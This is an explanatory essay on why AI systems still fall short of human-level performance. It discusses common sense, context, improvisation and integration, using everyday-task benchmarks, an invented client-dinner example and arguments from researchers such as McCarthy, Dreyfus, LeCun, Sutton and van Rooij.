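# Why AI still falls short of human-level performance: common sense, context, improvisation and the joining of abilities

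## What human-level AI means, and the four things said to be missing

Human-level AI is AI that performs as well as people at most of the tasks people do. Alan Turing discussed the idea in the late 1940s, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began writing programs for general intelligence in 1954. Many writers now call the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. There is no agreed test for it, and current systems are hard to judge because they solve problems in research-level mathematics but still fail at office chores that a competent assistant would finish in a morning.

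*ShellBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 100 everyday tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, describes the work as reconciling expenses, replying to long email threads, booking venues and sorting files, in workspaces full of receipts and out-of-date records. When the test came out on 24 November 2026, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the work. Astra succeeded on all three identical runs of a task less than half the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Across the models, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and in another task they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%.

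Results look better on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports a score of 80% for Astra, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The 80% is probably too high, because OpenAI wrote the test and graded its own model, and users spelled out the personal context they would give it, but the thirty-point rise in nine months is harder to dismiss.

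People usually give four reasons for such failures. The systems lack common sense, they do not know enough about the particular situation, they cope badly when nobody has given them a method, and their separate abilities do not work together reliably. Judging any of these reasons requires some idea of what the systems are.

### How a current system is built and run

The central component is a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from those before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. After trillions of corrections, the network has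 learned grammar, many facts, and much of how people reason in writing.

Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of attempt that earned reward more likely. A checker is easy to build when the answer is a number or a program that must run. A checker that judges whether a client enjoyed the evening is much harder to build, which may partly explain why AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in running errands.

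A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't retain what it encounters in use. Anything it needs to learn about a particular job has to fit in its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that long context windows are a workaround for missing long-term memory, and that they are expensive to run and can't support jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

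A model alone only produces output. To let it act, developers put software around it, called a harness, which gives it tools, stores notes and selects its input at each step. The harness places the goal and a description of the tools in the model's context window. The model writes a request, such as to search the mailbox for "dinner". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the window. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of time. A language model run in a loop like this is an agent.

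The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. UA.News reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% on ShellBench in one harness, Pi, and 38.1% in another, Claude Code. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with better ones, with no change to the model. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluators should test the whole system, though they admit this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A claim that "AI cannot do this" is therefore nearly always about a particular model in a particular harness on a particular date.

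### Three ways of counting

Some definitions of human-level AI are based on tasks, and others on whole occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a common definition of each kind. The first requires a system to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. The second requires it to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The two differ because a job is more than a series of tasks. Somebody also has to find out what needs doing, and for whom.

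Other definitions are based on lists of mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide the mind into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Burnell and colleagues also list ten. Eight are building blocks, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, need several of the eight at once. They compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and expect a system that is seriously weak in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

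How close AI comes to human performance on a test depends partly on whether the test supplies the relevant facts. Writing a private equity memo from supplied figures, with a brief and a set format, resembles a task in GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, in which expert graders compared the output of models and professionals without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, presents a deal as a junior associate would meet it, using a mock purchase of a snack company with the relevant facts scattered across about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, nearly every model scored zero in finance, and the best scored 12%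 over all eleven fields. Models that can write the memo therefore mostly cannot yet do the associate's work. Having to find the facts doesn't explain the whole drop, because GDPx is also harder and longer in other ways (the default limit is eight hours a task).

Scoring AI on separate abilities gives yet another result. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 57% overall in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

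Saying "most" rather than "all" is also a choice. AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would be far better than a human at many of them, and would look "very super-human". If "human-level" only means worth as much as a person on balance, a microscope might already qualify. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) ranks agents that can do everything higher on its scale of generality than those that can work across the majority of human cognitive domains. Another choice is whether to count physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills. In the simulated humanoid test that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one that led ShellBench, played a toy piano but got no laundry into the washing machine.

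*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It therefore rejects the human yardstick altogether and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it is weaker when the question is about ordinary work, because the natural comparison is with the person who would otherwise do it.

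### The client dinner

An invented example helps distinguish the four obstacles. A manager tells an AI assistant with access to her email, calendar and the web to "book the usual place for the client dinner", but the usual place is closed.

The assistant needs contextual knowledge before it can start. This is knowledge of the particular situation, such as a firm's habits, a client's history or the unwritten standards of a project. If the assistant books the bistro that appears most often in the calendar, and that is where the manager has lunch with her sister, it has failed because it lacked context. A decent rule of thumb for recognising this kind of failure is that a clever stranger on her first day might well have made the same mistake. Some of the missing knowledge will be in a file, and some will be tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's word for what people know and use but cannot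 fully put into words.

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things and people that nearly all adults share, and the ability to apply it unprompted. Suppose the assistant finds the right restaurant and reads on its website that it is closed for building work until March, but still submits the booking form for Thursday and tells the manager she has a table. A person could spot this mistake without knowing anything about the firm.

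The assistant might instead recognize that the restaurant is closed but have nothing else to try, so it fills in the form again or hands the job back as impossible. It lacks improvisation, the ability to reach a goal by finding or changing a method along the way when no known method fits. A good human assistant would work out why the restaurant was the usual choice (quiet, a private room, ten minutes from the office) and look for those things elsewhere. She might also ring the closed restaurant and ask where the chef is cooking in the meantime.

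The last thing missing is integration, the combining of perception, memory, reasoning, planning and action in one system that works from start to finish. Without it, the assistant can fail at the whole task even though it would pass separate tests of reading email, choosing restaurants and writing invitations. It finds an old email saying that the client is vegetarian, picks a good substitute and books it for the right night, but then copies last year's invitation and sends the client to the closed restaurant.

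Real failures rarely fit just one of the four categories. Finding a substitute takes improvisation, but it also takes context, because the assistant has to know why the old place was suitable. The simplest fix is to ask the manager, and a failure to ask could equally count as a lack of common sense or of improvisation. Filip Ilievski, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told USC Today that a lack of common sense is a key obstacle to integrating AI capabilities, which would make one of the four a cause of another.

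ShellBench's forgotten school pick-up has the same ambiguity. If the agent never came across the pick-up, it lacked context. If it read about the pick-up but didn't see that somebody must be at the school gate, it lacked common sense. If it saw that but lost track of it twenty steps later, it failed at integration. The 79.5% figure is consistent with any of these. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to supply one missing ingredient, for instance by putting the relevant fact in the instruction, and see whether the failure goes away.

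### Bounded and common-sense situations

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 2007 essay in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", draws a distinction that bears on all four. He separates two "informatic situations", meaning the kinds of information and reasoning available to a person or program. In a bounded situation, a person has decided beforehand what to take into account. For example, an astronomer who computes a comet's orbit from gravity alone has already chosen to ignore the gas escaping from the comet. In the common-sense situation, nothing limits in advance which facts may matter, and the machine has to decide for itself which ones to consider.

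*A Lot of Concepts*, a page of definitions on McCarthy's Stanford website, gives the medical program Mycin as an example of a bounded system. Its designers enabled it to reason about diseases, symptoms and drugs, but not about doctors or events in time. McCarthy (2006) remarked in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* that nobody could tell Mycin that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. When a bounded system leaves out something important, its designers rebuild it. People have no designer to do this for them, so they must be able to take in new kinds of fact as they go.

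His best illustration of the other kind is an exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. The student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time the fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A marker grading such replies needs to know about roofs and janitors as well as physics, and nobody could list beforehand everything that might be relevant.

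The 2006 paper has an example even closer to the client dinner. A woman shopping for dinner remembers that her son, who is flying in that afternoon, likes steak, and she decides to check whether his plane is on time. Flight times had not mattered to her shopping until then. McCarthy held that handling such changes requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion without contradicting any earlier fact. For example, someone concludes that a bird can fly, then drops that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. "Book the usual place" is likewise a sound plan until someone reads the notice on the website.

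The distinction explains part of the opening puzzle. Someone who sets a mathematics problem or writes a prompt with every needed detail has usually bounded the task already, whereas the manager has not bounded it at all. McCarthy complained that researchers were settling for bounded situations by leaving to humans the parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do. The gap between GDPval and GDPx suggests that his complaint still applies to some extent.

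It only partly applies to language models, though, because McCarthy was writing about programs that reason in formal logic over concepts their designers had chosen. He noted in 2006 that no AI system could learn facts from ordinary language on web pages, but language models now do this routinely. They have no fixed list of things they can talk about, so it takes evidence to judge how well they cope when nobody has set the limits in advance.

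The definition of common sense also matters. *Where lies the grail?* (Hasselberger and Lott, 2023) argues that prominent discussions of human-level AI rely on sketchy, one-sided conceptions of common sense. Two of the works above define it very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as background knowledge, tested with questions such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, and GPT-4 already got full marks for it. In McCarthy's most demanding formulation, a program has common sense if it can act effectively in the common-sense situation to achieve its goals. An assistant could have the background knowledge and still fail McCarthy's test by sending the client to a locked door.

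People draw four lessons from failures like the botched dinner. Some hold that current learning methods cannot close the gap, however much data and computing power developers add. Others think a few specific abilities, such as lasting memory, are missing and the rest are largely in place. A third group expects current methods to close the gap as training and harnesses improve. A fourth thinks the problem lies in workplaces rather than in the models, because the knowledge of what is "usual" there is held in people's heads and habits. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can address: whether current systems have common sense, how much missing context holds them back and whether anyone can supply it, whether they can act when no method is given, whether small errors add up over long tasks, and whether separate abilities can be joined into one dependable system.

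## The view that current learning methods cannot close the gap

Some researchers expect today's kind of AI to keep improving on tests but still fall short in ordinary work, however much data and computing power developers add. Their reasons vary widely. A few think human-level AI is impossible, or out of reach in practice, while others want to build it themselves with other methods. Several of the arguments predate language models and were aimed at quite different programs, so they may not fully apply to current systems.

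### Skill, rules and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the earliest of these arguments in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. It applied to the expert systems researchers built later that decade, which followed rules such as "if the engine turns over but won't start, check the fuel". *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that some of these programs were very competent, notably in medical diagnosis and machine repair, but that none performed at the level of an expert. Dreyfus thought the problem was that they relied on rules at all, while many researchers thought they needed more rules and facts.

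Dreyfus started from how skilled people behave. An expert doesn't act by consulting known rules, and there may be no rule that describes what she does. Even when she can state a rule, she can't say how she tells that it is relevant to the case in front of her. A programmer could add a rule about when to apply the first one, but that rule would need another, and so on without end. At some point a person simply sees what matters. Dreyfus concluded that a program with only rules and facts would never match an expert.

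In the client dinner example, nobody can list every exception to the rule that "the usual place" is wherever the manager most often takes clients. The rule works until the place closes or this particular client falls out with the owner. McCarthy's common-sense situation raises the same problem, but he hoped that a better logic would deal with it.

Philosophers call one version of this the frame problem. According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that human-level thought requires solving it. In its general form the problem is intractable, meaning that the computing time required soon becomes impossibly long as the problem grows. Guerzhoy points out that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. If people can rely on rough judgements of relevance, a machine might be able to as well.

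Dreyfus's argument may not apply to language models, since nobody writes rules of relevance into them. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that it does, because a neural network forms its own rules during training, these rules then stay fixed, and retraining takes too long to keep up with a changed situation. This is less convincing for language models than for the image and sensor systems the column mostly discusses, because a language model with fixed weights can still respond to a notice that entered its context window a second ago.

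Dreyfus can also be read narrowly, as making a claim only about rules that experts can state. The success of neural networks supports that claim, since much of the progress came after researchers stopped writing such rules down. On a broader reading, he was denying that any computer could have skill, including one running a neural network, which also does arithmetic according to fixed rules. His premises don't support this broader claim, because an expert's inability to state her rules is weak evidence about whether some mechanical process in her brain produces the skill.

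*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that a developer would have to model to produce it. One standard objection is that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems. A simpler objection is that developers may not need an adequate model of a brain. Language models, for example, started holding conversations before anyone had an adequate mathematical theory of conversation.

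Dreyfus's narrower claim would be much weaker if a system with no handwritten guidance reliably picked out the one fact that mattered in situations its developers had not foreseen. The ShellBench agents that mostly overlooked the school pick-up don't meet that standard, but their failure alone doesn't show whether more training would fix the problem.

### Having knowledge and using it

Suppose a guest at a party asks a robot waiter for wine, and the glass the robot picks up has a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot shouldn't pour the wine. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, ask how often any text mentions this and how often a robot will need to know it. The answer to both questions is probably "almost never". But a vast number of equally unlikely mishaps are possible, and a robot that works at parties for long enough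 will meet some of them.

Davis and Marcus describe a long tail, in which a few cases come up constantly and a huge number hardly ever do. A system that learns from examples picks up the common cases first, so they expect it to reach a mediocre level quickly and then improve more and more slowly. Their argument is more that further progress would take great effort than that it is impossible.

Davis and Marcus say that an intelligent robot would presumably work out the cockroach case from more general knowledge, but it is hard to decide how general that knowledge should be. Sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot but not in the pin. A rule about pins and carrots is useless for nails and wood, but a rule that any sharp object leaves a hole in whatever it enters is wrong about water, which closes up at once. They wrote in 2015 that nobody had a general solution.

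They also blamed incentives. A system with only a little common sense is not very useful, so the rewards come only near the end of a long project, and developers prefer work that brings rewards at every stage. Language models seem to have avoided this problem, because text prediction was commercially valuable long before it produced dependable common sense.

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, go further and argue that no quantity of facts would be enough. Their main example is Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down what everybody knows, such as that people who die stay dead. By 2019 Cyc had millions of such facts and more than 1,100 modules for drawing conclusions from them. Brachman and Levesque still regard it as a kind of fact calculator, because a user has to choose the question, run the system and decide what the answer is useful for.

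They define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge, gained from experience, effectively in pursuit of ordinary, practical goals. Using knowledge effectively means recalling the right piece of it at the right moment. A store of facts, whatever its size, doesn't determine when to consult it, which facts to recall, or when to give up and try something else, so adding facts doesn't solve the main problem. The assistant that submits the booking form after reading that the restaurant is closed already has the fact it needs but fails to use it.

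Brachman and Levesque also suggest that people follow routines for most of the day, such as walking the dog or driving to work, and need common sense when something odd happens. It gives them a quick explanation or a plausible next step. If that fails, they think more slowly and carefully. A machine would need some mechanism for switching between routine, common sense and careful thought. Its presence cannot be shown by quiz-like tests such as the Winograd test, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

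Their argument is a stronger objection to piling up facts than to learning. They leave open whether a system could learn such a mechanism or whether someone would have to design it in. Reinforcement learning on agents partly trains it, since it rewards good choices of the next step. If agents trained this way handled rare mishaps about as well as common ones, both pairs of authors would have to reconsider their views.

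The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says AI systems lack understanding. In the late 2010s she collected failures that no person would produce. A translation program put "the pig in the pen" into French with the word for a writing instrument. Programs that played a video game better than any human failed when somebody moved the paddle or changed the colour of the background. She reasons that a system that understood the situation would ignore irrelevant changes, and these systems did not. On this view, experimenters can test understanding by changing irrelevant details and seeing whether performance holds up, so the verdict on the programs of that time doesn't automatically extend to later ones.

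### Bodies, text and world models

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily be made to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without effort and don't realize how complicated these skills are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are still bad at it, but it may not be very hard in itself. If so, the skills that seem effortless should be the most difficult to build. Judging other people's motives and noticing what deserves attention are also old skills, which would help to explain why a system can do research mathematics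 but fail as an office assistant.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which problems will be hard. Face recognition also fits the paradox poorly, because it is a skill that evolved long ago and computers have become good at it. One plausible reason is that photographs of faces are plentiful, whereas there are few recordings of what a hand feels while it folds a shirt, so the supply of examples may matter as much as the age of the skill.

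Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar argument against language models. He argues that a system can't plan in an unfamiliar situation without a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. Animals and small children acquire one largely by watching and moving about, and most of what they learn this way is never written down because no one needs it explained. He concludes that predicting text won't produce an adequate world model. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he noted that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed.

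The 2022 paper also describes what LeCun would build instead. Nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, so his design does not try to predict every detail of a video. An encoder network turns what the camera records into a compact description that omits most of the unpredictable detail. A second network, the predictor, takes this description and a proposed action and predicts the next compact description. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the description that the encoder later computes from the real scene. To act, the system runs several possible sequences of actions through the predictor, estimates how bad each outcome would be, and carries out the best sequence. LeCun calls the predictive part a joint embedding predictive architecture.

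LeCun has not softened his view since writing the paper at Meta, and he now works at AMI Labs on alternatives to today's language models. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he suggested this spring that current models are not intelligent, because the sign of intelligence is solving new problems without prior training. Taken literally, that would rule out people too. The teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours has already spent sixteen years watching things move, so those hours are only the last part of the training. LeCun could accept this, since the world model forms during those years, but it means the fair comparison is with what a machine can learn quickly after long, general training.

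Guerzhoy makes the claim more precise. Universal approximation theorems show, roughly, that a large enough neural network can approximate any of a very wide range of functions as closely as you like. A network could therefore probably contain a world model, but the theorems don't show that training will find the right weights. LeCun's argument then becomes the claim that a model cannot learn an adequate world model from a feasible amount of text. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments similarly reduce to claims about what a model can learn, including several that sound more absolute.

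A claim about feasible amounts of text can be tested. It would be weaker if a model trained mostly on text could predict the results of actions in unfamiliar physical settings, or could direct a robot through a new chore after a little practice. The robot results so far are mixed. Astra managed the bottles, but its successor failed with the laundry. Even a clear success might not count against the claim, because developers now train models on much more than text.

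### A world bigger than any training set

Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, objects that developers stop a model's learning once they have trained it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sutton and a former student, sets out their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or any simulator in which an agent could train. An agent can therefore only approximate the world. An approximation that works in one place and time will go wrong in another, so the agent has to keep correcting it from its own experience for as long as it operates.

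Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, which is training data generated by models or other programs, "a big mistake". Their hypothesis helps explain why. A simulator leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of, and generating more data with it doesn't fill those gaps. A training set assembled last year also can't include the fact that the usual restaurant closed last week.

An assistant could learn about the closure by reading the website, though, without any change to its weights. Developers can also retrain their models every few months. Sutton's premises show that an agent needs some way of updating, but they don't alone show that the updating has to happen in the weights and never stop. That stronger claim is more plausible for things that nobody can put in a short note, such as how to handle a difficult client whom a colleague has known for years.

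Sutton makes two concessions in the interview. He puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when developers train it on something new, and it is a main reason why they fix the weights at release. Sutton bases his confidence on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps resetting a small number of little-used units so that the network stays able to learn. The published method dealt with a related problem, the gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new, so the cure for forgetting still has to be demonstrated.

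Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to attempt this. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. If they succeed by adding a better learning rule to familiar networks, Sutton's disagreement with the rest of the industry will look narrower. Some of his opponents already partly agree with him. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also counts learning from experience among the things still missing.

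A good test of Sutton's view would be to give the same job to a new employee and to a model with fixed weights and a large file of notes. If the model still did the job as well as the employee after a year, there would be little reason to insist that its weights must change continually.

### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

These arguments all rest on observations about people and machines, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof. They grant that human thought is a kind of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They ask whether an engineer could find such a program using methods that learn from examples.

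They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with ideal data. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*, and each sample is a pair: a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, *b*. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of the strings that describe situations. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the smaller set that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find an algorithm *A*, with a program no longer than some limit *K*, such that

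Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the probability that a random guess looks human. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, the fraction is 1%. Ingenia's algorithm only has to beat this by the margin ε(*n*), and her method only has to succeed with probability δ(*n*). Both can be small, but for large *n* they must stay above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*, so they can't shrink exponentially. She may use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

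A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. An exponential-time method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need more steps at *n* = 300 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The proof borrows a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the samples are pairs of a string *x* and a single bit *y*, and there is a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size *k* predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The rest of the proof runs by contradiction:

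1. Suppose that some fast method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to *M*, as though each *x* were a situation and each *y* a human response. Set *K* equal to *k*. A random guess is now right half the time.
3. *M* returns a program. Test the program on new samples. Do this many times, though only a polynomial number, and keep the most accurate program.
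4. If a perfect program exists, *M* will very probably have found one that clearly beats chance. If no program beats chance, *M* cannot have found one.
5. The accuracy of the best program therefore gives the answer to Perfect-vs-Chance, and gives it quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so *M* does not exist.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions. Any system that developers build in the near future will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could learn each separate ability efficiently and then join the abilities efficiently, they would have an efficient solution to the whole problem, which the theorem forbids. On this view, the missing integration of abilities is a mathematical necessity.

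The main objection is that the meaning of *D* changes during the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in step 2. The proof therefore needs *M* to work on all such distributions. A method could work very well on human behaviour and still fail on the peculiar distributions of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

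He points out that the mathematics never uses the fact that the data come from people, so the same proof would show that no computer can efficiently learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Computers had learned to do this by 2012. The proof would even show that they cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Computers could learn to label the photographs because the photographs have structure and the networks' design suited it. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random letters.

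Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and an example of unlearnable behaviour that matters. One might argue that human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. Guerzhoy grants that some human outputs are unlearnable. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret random key that is not in the data, no method can learn to predict the results, but nobody regards this as a way in which AI falls short of people.

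van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, on the grounds that real engineers have dirtier data and harder conditions than Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some ways and harder in another, since she has to cope with every distribution. This seems decisive against the headline claim. His paper appeared in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, and he repeats the criticism in his taxonomy of the same year.

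The taxonomy adds a more speculative point. Intractability results of this sort assume that certain hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Guerzhoy argues that the Earth is a physical system that has already produced creatures with human-level language, which would have been an exponentially unlikely accident if producing them were intractable. But evolution had billions of years and didn't work from recordings of human behaviour, so a process that was feasible for the Earth may still be impractical for a company.

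Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute yet no efficient method can learn them from examples, and this more modest result still holds. So showing that a network could represent an ability does not show that training will find it. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

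*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related theorem about what such claims can mean. If a critic can choose how often each task on a finite list comes up, a system's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task, because the critic can choose that task every time. A system that gets 99% on ninety-nine tasks and zero on the hundredth therefore has a lowest possible average of zero. The same is true of a person who can't do one of the tasks, such as a brilliant lawyer who can't swim when swimming is on the list. Anyone who claims that a system has or lacks general intelligence therefore has to specify which tasks count and how often they arise.

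van Rooij and colleagues also make a prediction that doesn't depend on the proof. They expect rigorous tests to expose large differences between AI and people every time, and they expect performance not to scale up to situations of real complexity. They would be wrong about this if a system behaved like people under hostile and unbiased testing, and went on doing so as the situations grew longer and more complicated.

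## The view that a few specific abilities are missing

Many people who build large models agree that something is missing, but they expect to add it to the models rather than replace them. The most prominent is Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that Hassabis, speaking in New Delhi in February 2026, listed continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release), long-term planning and consistency as missing abilities.

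His complaint about consistency is about jaggedness, or very uneven ability. A system can reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary mathematics wrong if the question is worded a certain way. Human experts don't usually fail at easy problems in their own field.

A month earlier, Hassabis had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs", though he said scaling up existing ideas might be enough. He was sure that large models will be a key component of AGI and unsure only whether they will be the whole system, whereas LeCun considers them a dead end.

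In January, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, and in February he expected it in five to eight. His definition of AGI requires every cognitive ability that people have, including Einstein's ability to come up with a new theory of physics, and he would add physical skill as well. Ordinary office work, such as booking a client dinner, requires much less, so his estimates are little help in predicting when AI will be able to do it.

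Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, is more concerned with ordinary work. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building small tools for his show with language models. He rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, but was bothered most that they didn't get better. His human editors notice small things, think about what the audience liked, and improve. Patel concludes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get better with practice, and less because of raw intelligence.

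He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. The teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil has to play Charlie Parker from the notes. Nobody would learn that way, however good the notes became.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) adds the case of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily be trained to do this. Patel agrees, but argues that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and will have a different small task for her next week, and that nobody will build a training programme for each one. He also notes that developers pay for practice versions of web browsers and spreadsheets, which he thinks would be pointless if they expected models to learn on the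 job soon. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because teaching a skill once is cheaper if every customer needs it, even if models could learn it on the job. Patel grants this for common tools, but replies that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy*) that nobody would yet hire an agent as an intern because it wasn't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, and wouldn't remember what people told it. He compared current networks to a brain with some parts missing. He said they have something like a cortex but nothing that obviously corresponds to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. He thought these problems were solvable but would take about a decade, an estimate he described as intuition from some fifteen years in the field.

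Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of this. Wiblin notes that Karpathy called agents "slop" and two months later said they were "rocking the profession". An agent can be very useful to programmers without being able to learn on the job, so the reversal doesn't remove anything from his list. But it makes his ten-year estimate harder to rely on, because that estimate was also an intuition about how quickly agents would improve.

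Learning from experience is the one item that Hassabis, Patel, Karpathy and Oriol Vinyals, the Gemini co-lead, all name.

### Why a released model doesn't learn on the job

A released model's weights are fixed, so it can learn about a job only through its context window. Karpathy compares the window to working memory, and the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. This difference is why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window.

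In the same interview, Patel gave rough figures for the difference. Meta trained the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.07 bits of weights per token. For each token in the context window, the computer stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, about 35 million times as much. The comparison measures storage, which isn't the same as learning, but it shows how much detail is lost in training.

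Models can learn within their context window. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model why, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement was gone once the session ended.

Developers can't simply let the session run for ever. In the standard design, called a transformer, the network compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computing for these comparisons grows with the square of the session's length. Someone who took in five tokens a second through six months of working days would take in about 18 million tokens. To hold them all, a model with a million-token window would need a window eighteen times as long and over 300 times as much computing for the comparisons. A reader who had worked on the problem for almost three years commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the first few examples in a window help a lot and later ones help much less.

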